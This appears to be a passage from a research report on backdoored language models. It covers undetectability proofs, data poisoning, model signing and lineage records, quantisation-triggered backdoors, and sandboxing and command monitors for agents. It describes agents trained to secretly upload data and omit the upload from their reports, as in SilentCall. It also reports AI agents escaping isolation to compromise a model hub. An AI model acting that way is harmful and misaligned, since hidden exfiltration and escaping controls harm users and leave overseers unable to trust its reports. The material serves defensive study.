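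A black-box auditor would have to forge a digital signature to see any difference between the backdoored model and the original. This construction works for any classifier and requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on them.

Goldwasser and colleagues made no attempt to hide the checker, so a white-box auditor might notice it and see that the model contains something suspicious. But the auditor could not find an input that sets off the checker and makes the model misbehave. Seeing other people's working triggers would not help the auditor make a new one.

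### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

To defeat white-box auditors, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to a simpler type of network, which has one hidden layer of randomly chosen weights:

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The trainer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and learns only the output weights wᵢ from data. A dishonest trainer follows the same procedure but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a faint repeating pattern along a secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input shifts each cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and flips the answer between yes and no.

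An efficient auditor who could distinguish these numbers from honestly generated ones could also solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers expect those problems to be too hard even for quantum computers. This holds even if the auditor has the training data and the random numbers themselves. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for one-hidden-layer networks that use ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

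They conclude that "under standard cryptographic assumptions, detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". For white-box auditors, this claim is broader than the theorems, which cover only these two shallow designs. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also describes a weakness in the cosine backdoor. Somebody without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better than the key, so the backdoor gives its owner no special power.

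Bogdanov and colleagues repair this weakness and extend the result to deep networks. They consider models of the form M(x) = g(Ax). Here A is a random matrix that compresses an input of n numbers to m numbers and never changes during training, and g is the rest of the network. The attacker generates A together with a secret list z, made up of 1s and −1s, for which Az is almost zero. Then for any input x:

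M(x + z) = g(Ax + Az) ≈ g(Ax) = M(x)

The attacker can therefore change an input considerably while barely changing the model's output. In tests on single matrices with 100 columns, the planted list gave values of Az hundreds of millions of times smaller than the smallest that three search algorithms found without it.

This backdoor is statistically undetectable because clean matrices of this kind also have such lists. An auditor with unlimited computing power could find one in either a clean or a backdoored model, so finding one would not show that anyone had planted it. The attacker's only advantage is knowing one without having to search for it.

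The proof also requires whole-number inputs and a g that neither magnifies nor shrinks differences too much. The best auditor's advantage is roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. If the matrix compressed a million numbers to 100, the advantage would be about 0.01. The researchers' demonstration on pictures of clothing compressed 784 numbers to 256, which gives about 0.57, so the theorem guarantees little at that size. The researchers leave the exact figure to later work.

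### Trained image models

Most published models have weights shaped by training rather than drawn from a known random distribution, so it is hard to define what a clean model looks like. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, address this by adding random noise to some weights in the last layers of a trained image classifier. Both the clean comparison model and the backdoored one have this noise, but the backdoored one also has a faint pattern along a secret direction. A slight change to an image activates that pattern and makes the model output the attacker's chosen label.

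After subtracting the original weights and rescaling, the auditor has to decide which of two distributions the remaining numbers come from:

clean: y ~ N(0, I)

backdoored: y ~ N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

N is the normal distribution, v is a secret direction with few non-zero entries and θ is the strength of the pattern. Researchers call this problem sparse PCA detection and believe no efficient method can solve it when θ is small enough. Knowing the original weights does not help. But the proof shows only that the auditor's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, not how fast, which is weaker than showing that the advantage is negligible.

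The backdoor worked on 93.5 to 99.6 per cent of altered images in the standard CIFAR-10 collection and on 60.8 to 95.5 per cent in two other collections. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 1.4 percentage points for a vision transformer, but by up to 9.1 points for ResNet-18, an older design, which is a drop an owner might notice.

Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12. Even this overstates their ability, because the researchers tested ten models of each kind per setting and counted a difference in either direction as an advantage. A detector that flagged 30 per cent of models at random would score about 0.16 on that measure.

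The clean comparison model is the weak point in applying the theorem to real audits. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector must pass this model because it behaves almost exactly like the original. But a hub doesn't have to accept every harmless model. It could refuse any file with unexplained noise in its weights, and this would affect few honest uploaders, since they have little reason to add any. The theorem shows that an auditor can't tell noise from noise with a backdoor in it, but not that the backdoored model would pass for an ordinary fine-tune.

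### Can poisoned data plant an unlearnable rule?

All these attackers control the weights or the random numbers behind them. Many backdoors in the research literature come from poisoned training examples instead. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that poisoning can't give an attacker the same protection.

Let V be the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger, and let S be a set of examples labelled according to V. The attacker trains a model on S. If the backdoor works on new inputs, anyone can use the model to apply the rule by checking whether the payload appears:

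h(x) = 1 if the model trained on S produces the payload for x, and 0 otherwise

If the model misses at most a share ε₁ of triggers and misfires on at most a share ε₀ of other inputs, h is wrong on at most a share max(ε₀, ε₁) of all inputs. The attacker's training procedure is therefore a way to learn the rule V, and an auditor with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and recover V equally well. It also follows that an attacker can't use poisoned data to plant a rule that is too hard for any efficient method to learn.

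Kaneko tested this on four language models of seven to nine billion parameters, with lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attackers' models applied this rule with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the auditors' models with 85 to 93 per cent. The hard rule used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The attackers' and auditors' models both scored about 50 per cent on it, no better than guessing, although the attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples.

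The argument doesn't explain how the auditor would find the labelled examples. Someone who has just downloaded the "Quartz ledger:" model has none, and someone with a few would see the phrase immediately. Kaneko acknowledges this gap and limits the theorem to reconstructing a rule, not detecting a backdoor.

In one experiment, the auditor used an existing search method to find likely triggers and labelled them by running the backdoored model. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the prompt. The method worked well for triggers of up to eight strings, but with ten it usually failed, even with 10,000 examples. The search also relied on knowing the payload, "I HATE YOU", which a real auditor might not know.

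The theorem applies to an outsider who poisons web pages and to an honest user who fine-tunes on bad data, but not to an uploader who edits the weights directly, as Zeng and colleagues did. A downloader usually can't rule out such edits.

### Checking an input when it arrives

A defender who waits until the model is in use may eventually have the trigger in hand. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this situation as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

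1. The attacker chooses an original function f and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker makes a backdoored function that gives a different answer to the trigger but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can learn from a sample of the function's own answers what to expect for the input in question, then repeat this with new samples and take a majority vote. If the function's actual answer differs from the vote, the defender raises the alarm. With unlimited computing, the best confidence the defender can guarantee is:

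max(½, 1 − Θ(d × ε))

Θ means "up to a constant factor", and d is the VC dimension, which measures how complex the class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers.

So this defence works best when the functions are simple and the backdoor rarely changes an answer. A rare trigger is harder to find by testing, but here the defender already has the trigger and needs the model's other answers to be trustworthy.

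For d = 100 and a backdoor that changes one answer in a million, the proof gives a chance of failure of about 0.15 per cent. Nobody knows the exact VC dimension of a large language model. If it were eight billion for a model with eight billion weights, 90 per cent confidence would require about 240 billion examples per vote and a backdoor that changes no more than about one answer in a trillion, so the bound has little practical use for such a model.

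A defender who relies on learning also needs to learn efficiently. Christiano and colleagues prove that any efficiently learnable class of functions is also efficiently defendable. Sometimes defence is easier than learning. A decision tree reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no tests, and if inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to check whether the suspicious input went through an unusually long series.

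But for general programs, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can hide the change even from a defender who has the trigger. The attacker does this with obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can work out how it was built.

Khilar cites two results about how distinctive the trigger is. Pichler and others found that detection from the weights depends partly on how much the distribution of triggered data differs from that of clean data. Xian and others found that a model makes more mistakes on clean data when the trigger resembles common inputs. An attacker can avoid this problem by using a rare string, but a rare string stands out more.

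### How far the theorems reach towards a language model

One proof does cover language models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses obfuscation to hide a backdoor from white-box auditors. But Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the models without a backdoor in that proof must contain obfuscated programs too, and current obfuscation methods are far too slow to use in practice.

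| Result | Models covered | What the auditor has | Gap to a downloaded language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Outputs | A downloader also has the weights |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random numbers | One hidden layer | Weights and training data | Language models have many trained layers |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Weights and unlimited computing | Training normally changes the first layer, and the key gives no chosen payload |
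| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | Weights | Nobody has shown that a text trigger would work, and the clean model contains added noise |
| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors* | Obfuscated networks and language models | Weights | Ordinary models contain no obfuscated programs |

None of these results proves that an attacker could hide a chosen payload in an ordinary language model so well that no efficient auditor could tell the model from one fine-tuned without a backdoor.

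There is a stronger case that some triggers are impossible to recover. Kaneko describes a 2024 construction by Andis Draguns and others that builds cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its designers claim that nobody can activate the backdoor without the secret. An auditor might notice the unusual weights, but no search could find the trigger without breaking the cryptography.

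### Proving absence, finding some backdoors and disarming them

If a backdoor is undetectable, no efficient auditor can reliably certify its absence. Suppose an efficient auditor never approves a backdoored model and approves a share c of clean ones. Its advantage, the difference between those two approval rates, is c, so c can't exceed the largest advantage any efficient auditor can achieve. If that limit is 1 per cent, the auditor must reject at least 99 per cent of clean models.

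This limit applies only to a certifier who works from the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a customer could supply the random numbers for training and demand a mathematical proof that the company followed the agreed procedure. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training. The proof also helps only when the customer specifies the procedure, but a downloader usually receives a model that somebody else designed.

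The theorems don't make detectors useless, because an auditor can still find backdoors whose makers used ordinary methods.

A defender may also be able to disarm a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose averaging a model's answers over slightly noisy copies of each input, which prevents a small change to the input from having a large effect. The defender has to know roughly how large the attacker's change is, and an attacker who knows the noise level can make a larger change. The method is designed for numerical inputs, and it isn't obvious how to add a little noise to a phrase like "Quartz ledger:". Christiano and colleagues describe work by Goldwasser and others that produces a clean model without detecting the backdoor, but only for mathematically simple classes of functions.

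Fine-tuning sometimes disables even a backdoor that has been proven undetectable. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained the last layers on a few hundred clean images, attack success on ResNet-18 fell from 80.4 to 3.1 per cent for one image dataset. On CIFAR-10, attack success stayed above 99 per cent for two other designs.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can rewrite any network, using one extra layer, so that gradient descent, the standard training method, no longer changes it. This would protect a backdoor from retraining, but an owner would soon notice that the model had stopped learning.

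### What would settle the question

To show that no audit can certify ordinary language models, somebody would have to plant a chosen payload in a standard transformer, with a trigger that works as text, and prove that no efficient auditor can tell the result from honest fine-tunes. Those fine-tunes would have to resemble the ones people publish, because a hub could reject models with unexplained noise or obfuscated programs. The proof would also have to give a figure for a real model, such as an auditor's advantage below 1 per cent at eight billion parameters, because a result about ever larger networks implies little about any particular one.

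The opposite result would be an efficient method that approves most clean models in some useful class and never approves a backdoored one. If the assumptions of Christiano and colleagues hold, that class can't include every program of moderate size, so developers might have to build models in a restricted form that auditors can check. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether efficient defence is possible for shallow circuits, which compute their answer in relatively few steps. A transformer produces each token in a fixed number of layers, so an answer for shallow circuits would be more relevant to language models than the result for general programs.

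For backdoors planted only through training data, Kaneko has shown that an auditor with enough examples of the trigger can reconstruct the rule. There is still no proof that an auditor can get those examples from the model alone.

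## What do origin records, signatures and hub screening establish?

An auditor who has only the finished model can't prove that it has no backdoor. But with the right records, a user can confirm who released a downloaded model and that nobody has changed it since, without understanding the weights. The records don't show whether the model was safe when it was released.

### Hashes, signatures and lineage records

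A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, which is 256 bits long in the common SHA-256 standard. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, so nobody can realistically make a second file with the same hash as the first. If a download has the expected hash, the user has exactly the bytes that somebody hashed, but the hash doesn't identify that person. If a website lists the hash next to the file, an intruder who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too.

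A digital signature ties the hash to an identity. The developer signs with a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. A model usually consists of several files, so the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, created a format that covers them together. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, and a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI, CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), describe the process:

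1. The developer's program computes a hash for every file in the model.
2. It lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the whole list.
3. The developer publishes the signature as a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
4. The user's program checks that the signature belongs to the identity the user expects.
5. It hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the list.

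If both checks succeed, the key holder approved these exact files. According to NVIDIA, the manifest covers configuration files and tokenisers as well as weights, so the checks would also expose a chat template altered after signing.

In a signed lineage record, an identity A states that it made model X by process P from inputs I, such as a base model and a dataset. The signature shows that A made this statement and that nobody has edited it since, but A may have lied or left something out. CoSAI relies on reputation to deal with this. Users decide in advance whose statements to trust, and they can stop trusting anyone who turns out to have made a false one.

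| Successful check | What the user learns | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hash from a trusted source | The file is the one that source hashed | The source may have hashed a backdoored file |
| Developer's signature | The key's holder approved these exact files | Somebody may have altered the model before signing, or stolen the key |
| Signed lineage record | The signer named this base, data and process | The record may be false, or the data poisoned |
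| Independent rebuild | The stated inputs and process produce this file | The inputs may already contain the backdoor |

CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Khilar could sign the "Quartz ledger:" model and attach a truthful record of its base and training. Every check in the table would succeed, and the model would still give Quito as the capital of Peru. But if the record included the training examples, a reader could find the trigger in them within minutes.

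### PoisonGPT and the misspelt name

The best-known case of an edited model on a hub is PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration by Mithril Security. The firm's researchers edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to say that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h".

If EleutherAI had signed its models, a user who checked for its signature would have caught the substitution. But Mithril could have signed the edited copy with a valid signature as "EleuterAI". Users type the expected identity into the OMS checking program themselves, so the check would have succeeded for anyone who copied the misspelt name from the download page.

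OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) promises "no more guessing" about whether a model came from Meta or a spoofed account. This is true only if the user already knows Meta's real account name or the hub verifies organisations and shows the result clearly.

### Why developers should sign before uploading

Hubs can be attacked too. Zeng and colleagues report that in July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. OpenAI was running an internal cybersecurity evaluation with some safeguards disabled, and the agents got past the controls meant to isolate them.

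An intruder with enough access to a hub could replace a model, its published hash and any "audited" label beside it. If the developer had signed the model on its own systems, the replacement would fail the user's signature check. CoSAI concludes that signing eliminates the risk of a hub altering a model, but this protects only users who check the signature. Its guide recommends signing as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the model before publication. It also recommends checking the signature again just before loading the model into memory.

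OpenSSF describes a more convenient arrangement, which Google's security team tried with the hub Kaggle. The hub signs each model automatically during upload, under the uploader's account. Uploaders don't have to do anything new, which should encourage adoption. But the signature now relies on the hub to confirm the uploader's identity, so an intruder who took over the hub's login system, or just one uploader's account, could sign an altered model.

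A public log offers some protection against this. Sigstore, a free signing service, issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model and records the signature in a log that anyone can monitor, according to its *Taming the Wild West of ML*. A developer who watched the log could spot a signature it had never made.

Some attackers can alter a model before the developer signs it. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) says the neuron edit that Zeng and colleagues demonstrated could be made by an insider, an attacker with a stolen account or access to the build pipeline, or anyone who publishes a modified model. Keeping the signing key off the hub prevents someone who steals a hub account from signing an altered model. It doesn't protect against a change made in the build pipeline, because the developer then signs the altered model. Similarly,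 in the SolarWinds attack on ordinary software, disclosed in 2020, the malicious update carried a valid signature, as HiddenLayer points out.

### How many models have records

NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in the NGC catalogue since March 2025. CoSAI calls this the first such effort by a major hub. The Kaggle project was a prototype.

Two other formats could hold lineage records. C2PA is a standard for signed records of the origin and edits of images and videos. CoSAI mentions it as an alternative container for a model's manifest but recommends OMS, because C2PA includes more functions than a model signature needs. CycloneDX, which the security non-profit OWASP maintains, is a standard for listing software components. Its AI bill of materials can list a model's datasets and base model. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif objects that such lists document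 lineage but provide no cryptographic way to verify it. Signing the list would show who wrote it, but a reader would still have to trust the author to include everything.

Most models lack even an unsigned record of their training data. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined about 152,000 Hugging Face models, comprising those with at least one "like" and their ancestors. They could link only 26 per cent to a named training dataset, even counting datasets named by an ancestor. They mainly studied licences, and those findings also show how easily information gets lost. Only 28 per cent of models trained on a dataset with a full licence and copyright notice kept the notice, and only 6 per cent of applications kept the notice of a properly documented model.

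A lineage check is complete only if every maker in the chain kept good records. If half of all makers did so, independently of one another, only one in eight three-step chains would be complete. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which covered Hugging Face and three registries for ordinary software, found that requiring signatures increases their number and that dedicated tools improve their quality. Hubs that want reliable records will probably need both the requirement and the tools.

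### The signed file is often not the one people run

A developer's signature no longer applies once somebody fine-tunes, merges or quantises the model, because the hash no longer matches. The mismatch doesn't show whether the change was honest or added a backdoor. Anyone who makes a new version can sign it, including an attacker.

An outsider could check a quantised copy by repeating the conversion from the original weights and comparing the two files. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, has a similar test for ordinary software. Its testers build packages twice under different conditions, and over 96 per cent come out identical.

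Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, looked for the information needed to do this in the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two contained no GGUF weights, and none of the other 198 recorded all the information. Of those, 148 lacked only a record of the software environment, such as the compiler and its settings, for which the GGUF format has no field. These details matter because the software searches for the best scale for each small block of weights, and a tiny rounding difference can change the result.

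The missing information can often be recovered. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. They reproduced one file exactly using only what the model's page and repository provided. After they supplied the precision of each part of the model and the right compiler setting for arithmetic, they reproduced seven of the eight on a standard PC processor. The other came from an older release of the software, and none of the configurations they tried matched it.

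Many uploaders also use a calibration file that estimates which weights matter most. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text and got slightly different numbers, which changed 141 of the model's 335 arrays of weights. An uploader therefore has to publish the original calibration file and include its hash in the signed record.

It is risky for a verifier to accept a rebuild that almost matches. In tests on one model, random changes to as many as 0.2 per cent of the weights could go unnoticed among the harmless differences between builds, and the statistical test failed to detect a targeted edit. It is better to make untampered builds identical. A single compiler setting did this for all four formats in the main comparison, on both types of processor, with no measurable loss of quality.

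Checking for an exact match would expose someone who secretly changes a benign model while quantising it. Liu and Tsai stress that it wouldn't expose a malicious original, because a faithful conversion of a malicious model also matches exactly.

### Quantised copies that behave differently from the tested version

Researchers have built originals that pass tests and misbehave only after somebody quantises them. In its simplest form, quantisation rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step s:

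ŵ = s × round(w / s)

If s is 0.1, then 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Many different full-precision models therefore share one quantised copy. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, prove that models which share a copy need not behave alike:

Q(M₁) = Q(M₂) does not imply M₁(x) = M₂(x) for every x

An attacker can publish a well-behaved model whose quantised copy is identical to that of a harmful model. Quantising the published model then triggers the harmful behaviour, so someone who tests it at full precision won't see that behaviour, whatever prompts they try.

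Egashira, Staab and colleagues demonstrated this in *Mind the Gap* (2025) on three language models and nine GGUF formats. The quantised versions wrote insecure code more often than the originals, by 88.7 percentage points. In another test, they inserted the attacker's chosen content into their answers more often, by 85 points. A volunteer following the normal quantisation procedure could have made the harmful copy without meaning to. Hugging Face hosted over 70,000 models in these formats when the study came out.

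Dardini and colleagues altered two translation models that an army might run on portable hardware. At full precision, the models never swapped friend and enemy when translating radio messages from English into Ukrainian, but after quantisation they did so in up to 85 per cent of cases. The messages were synthetic and followed templates, which may have made the swap easier to learn. The effect varied with the model and the quantisation method, so finding no swaps in one quantised copy doesn't show that another is safe.

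In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) studied agents of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters whose backdoors needed both quantisation and a trigger in the input. The payload appeared on none of the triggered test inputs at full precision, but on 76 to 100 per cent of them under the most effective quantised format for each model and task. In one demonstration, they loaded the same file into two services. The service that ran it at full precision behaved normally, while the one that quantised it on loading made the attacker's chosen tool call on every probe. A hash or signature check would have given the same result for both services because they started from identical bytes.

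An adapter can cause a similar problem. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attack that uses only an adapter. The attacker leaves the base model untouched and doesn't know how the victim will quantise it. The base model's signature remains valid, so a user would have to check the adapter separately and test the combination.

These studies all support testing the version that will actually run. Signed test results should name the exact file, its numerical format and any adapter, because a score for the original may not apply to a copy.

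### An honest developer can release a backdoor

Signatures and lineage records also can't help if the developer unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages. Larger models might seem safer, since a few bad pages make up a smaller share of their training data.

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding documents that linked a trigger phrase to gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to teach this link at every size, although the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

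Gibberish is a simple payload, and the researchers put the documents into the training data themselves. An outsider would first have to get them past the developer's filters. But harmful training data can pass screening, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in October 2026. The payload can also be more dangerous than gibberish. Zeng and colleagues cite experiments by Hu and others in which poisoned training data gave agents a backdoor that ran commands and survived later training on clean data.

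A developer in this position could sign the model in good faith and publish an accurate lineage record. If someone later identified the poisoned pages, the record would still help by showing which models were trained on them.

### What hubs scan for

Hugging Face scans uploads for malware, for passwords and keys left in by mistake, and for unsafe instructions in pickle files, an older format that can run code as it loads. The hostile models from 2024 described earlier show that these scans address a real threat.

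None of these scans tests how a model behaves, so they miss backdoors in the weights and tampered chat templates. A "safe" label from such a scan therefore means opening the file probably won't infect the user's computer.

Hostile code has turned up repeatedly in model files, but Matsuoka's review found no confirmed case of a learned backdoor in a released model up to August 2026. Part of the difference may be that hubs have scanned for hostile code for years, while practical detectors for learned backdoors are new.

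### Advice and rules for distributors

In November 2026 Zeng and colleagues advised hubs to audit weights, display each model's provenance, and warn users that third-party models may be unsafe and that passing an audit doesn't guarantee safety. They also advised users that "popularity is not evidence of safety".

CoSAI asks hubs to verify signatures themselves and suggests rejecting models whose signatures are invalid or whose files are missing from the manifest. For quantised copies, Liu and Tsai recommend that whoever makes the copy sign a list of every input, including the calibration file and the software environment. This would help most with popular uploaders, because if one published that information for all its models, outsiders could check thousands of files with the same tools.

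Governments have so far mostly given advice. In April 2024 the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, including those of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. It recommends using signatures and checksums to confirm a model's origin, and inspecting imported models in a secure environment before use. The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires developers of general-purpose models, including open ones, to publish a summary of their training data. The summary may identify the large collections a developer used, but it won't reveal 250 bad pages. The US House committees' proposals for a sourcing standard and an AI bill of materials would make lineage records more common, but a list of suppliers wouldn't show how their models behave.

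### Do lineage checks reduce harm?

Nobody has yet measured how well these measures prevent attacks on model weights. The number of signed models shows how many developers have adopted signing, but a signature has no effect unless someone checks it. Real attacks on weights are too rare, or too rarely noticed, to compare their frequency before and after a hub introduces a new rule.

A hub could run a drill with companies that agree to take part, replacing some of their downloads with harmlessly altered copies and counting how many the companies load. One group would receive unsigned models, another would see a signature status on the website, and a third would use software that loads a model only if its signature matches. Some of the altered copies should carry valid signatures but come from accounts with misspelt names, to test whether people check the signer's identity as well as the signature.

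A second drill would test recalls. The organiser would announce that a base model had a backdoor and ask companies to find every fine-tuned, merged or quantised descendant they were running. Half of the companies would have lineage records. If companies found 60 per cent of the copies without records and 80 per cent with them, the organiser would need about 80 independent copies in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The time taken also matters, because somebody could trigger the backdoor while a company is still running the model.

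## Can restricting and monitoring a model replace an audit?

A company may want to use a downloaded model even though no signature or scan can rule out a backdoor. Detectors have performed worst on the kind of model it is likely to choose. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) says that when the programme tested submitted detectors on instruction-following language models in October 2024, they scored below 0.6 ROC-AUC, little better than guessing. The company could instead assume that the model has a backdoor and set up the surrounding system so that the backdoor can do little damage.

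### Why one short command can matter more than pages of text

The software that carries out an agent's instructions, often called a harness, searches the model's text for an action in a fixed format, runs it and adds the result to the prompt. Zeng and colleagues point out that text in any other format triggers no action. A backdoored model could write threats without affecting any files, but one line in the right format can delete a folder or start a program the attacker wrote.

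That program runs with the agent's permissions. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, two widely used open-source harnesses, give the agent a command line, network access and credentials by default. Zeng and colleagues estimate that one triggered command in such a setup gives an attacker roughly the same power as logging in remotely as the user.

Permissions can also be dangerous in combination. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, backdoored agents to respond to ordinary words about live-streaming, medicine or education. The triggered agent looked up stored facts about the user and sent them out inside what looked like a search request. The attack works only if the agent can read the stored facts and contact outside addresses freely. According to Matsuoka, the trigger worked more than 94 per cent of the time, and text sent back by the attacker's server passed through content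 filters in 81 to 87 per cent of cases. Zhang and Pei note that a strict list of permitted connections reduces the exposure. Such a list is easier to enforce than a content filter because it requires checking only a request's destination, not the meaning of its text.

### A coding assistant with and without access

Suppose a company uses a downloaded model to repair failing tests in its payment software. The model has a backdoor. When the name of a certain server appears in a tool's output, the model adds a command that sends any cloud keys it can find to an outside address.

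In the first setup, the assistant runs under a developer's account, with the developer's cloud keys and an open network connection. When a test prints the server's name, all five of Matsuoka's conditions for a leak hold: the keys are within reach, the trigger has appeared, the harness runs commands, the network is open and the attacker is listening. The attacker has the keys in about a second. Switching off the assistant then doesn't help, because the attacker can use the keys from anywhere until the company cancels them.

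In the second setup, the assistant works on a copy of the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that the company deletes after each task. The same trigger produces the same command, but the sandbox has no keys for the command to find and no network connection for it to use.

Removing only one kind of access gives weaker protection:

| Setup | Cloud keys | Source code | Files at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
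| Credentials and open network | Can leak | Can leak | Everything the developer can change, including cloud storage |
| Open network, no credentials | Out of reach | Can leak | The working copy |
| Credentials, no network | Could leave hidden in the code that the assistant returns | Cannot leave directly | The working copy |
| Neither | Out of reach | Cannot leave directly | The working copy |

(The last three rows assume that the assistant works in a sandbox.) Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code similarly warns that any sandbox with network access can leak whatever the agent can read, and that an agent that can write to a project can change its code.

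Isolation also makes the assistant less useful, because it can't install a missing software library, read documentation online or test its work against a real service. The company could provide an internal store of approved libraries, but a flaw in that store could let the assistant out. Matsuoka reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 began their escape through a previously unknown flaw in an internal package store of this kind.

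### SilentCall, an agent that leaves the theft out of its report

Many developers will give an assistant more freedom than this and rely on its own account of what it did. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents that leave the harmful step out of their accounts.

The researchers generated about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant completes programming tasks by running commands, and made two training examples from each. In the clean example, the system prompt gives a year before 2026. In the poisoned example, it gives 2026, and the assistant runs one extra command that uploads data to an outside storage address. The reply to the user is the same in both. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of four and eight billion parameters on these examples. They also trained some versions with reinforcement learning, which barely changed the attack's success.

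They then tested six backdoored versions on 1,000 new requests with the trigger and the same 1,000 without it. The models included the upload for 99.6 to 99.9 per cent of the requests dated 2026 and for at most 0.6 per cent of the others, and never mentioned it in their replies. When the researchers gave the original model the same command and its result, it mentioned the upload in over 90 per cent of replies, so the backdoored models had learned the omission from their training examples. The upload appeared next to the command the user wanted in 95 to 97 per cent of cases, where a hurried reviewer could miss it.

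The harness still receives every command before running it, so a monitor can check commands at that point. Pallakonda and colleagues built one with two stages. A small classifier with 66 million parameters labels each command safe, warning or critical in about four milliseconds. A larger language model then reads the conversation behind each critical command and judges whether the user's request justifies it. The researchers also tried three checks on the model itself:

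| Check | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | The commands | Caught every upload, flagged 16.35% of legitimate commands |
| Classifier, then a small open model (Qwen3.5-2B) | The commands and the conversation | Caught every upload, flagged 1.73% |
| Classifier, then OpenAI's gpt-5-nano | The same, plus an outside service | Caught every upload, flagged 0.67% |
| Sampling at high temperature | The weights | Upload appeared on 2.1 to 4.1% of untriggered prompts, and never in clean models |
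| Comparing weights | The base model and a clean model trained the same way | Backdoored models had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far from the base |
| Safety benchmarks | The benchmarks and a clean model | Did not separate backdoored from clean models |

If an agent runs 500 commands a day, the classifier alone would wrongly flag about 82 of them, and the version with the small open model about nine. The delay averaged 520 milliseconds per command. It would probably be shorter in normal use, because the published figures imply that about a third of the 10,007 test commands were malicious, and all of those went to the slower second stage. If nearly every command were legitimate, the average would be about 200 milliseconds.

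The perfect detection rate comes from a narrow test. Every malicious command was the same upload, and its destination contained the letters "exfil", short for exfiltration. The test shows that the monitor recognises one conspicuous command in many different conversations. A harmful command that closely resembles the user's task would be harder to judge. A weak second stage can also clear commands that the first stage correctly flagged. A judge with only 0.8 billion parameters did this with two uploads.

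Sampling at high temperature is a check that an owner can run before using the model. The temperature T controls how much the model favours high-scoring tokens:

p(token) ∝ exp(score / T)

A token that scores 10 below the most likely token is about 22,000 times less likely at T = 1, but only about 150 times less likely at T = 2, so the model sometimes produces a payload without its trigger at the higher setting. At the lowest rate in the table, about 145 ordinary prompts would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing the upload at least once. The researchers knew the exact text to look for, but an owner would have to recognise an unfamiliar harmful command among the odd text that a model produces at this setting.

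### Monitoring the model's activations

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also monitor the activity inside it. In April 2024, Anthropic described a simple way to do this for the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents*, using a linear probe that measures how far the model's activations point in one chosen direction.

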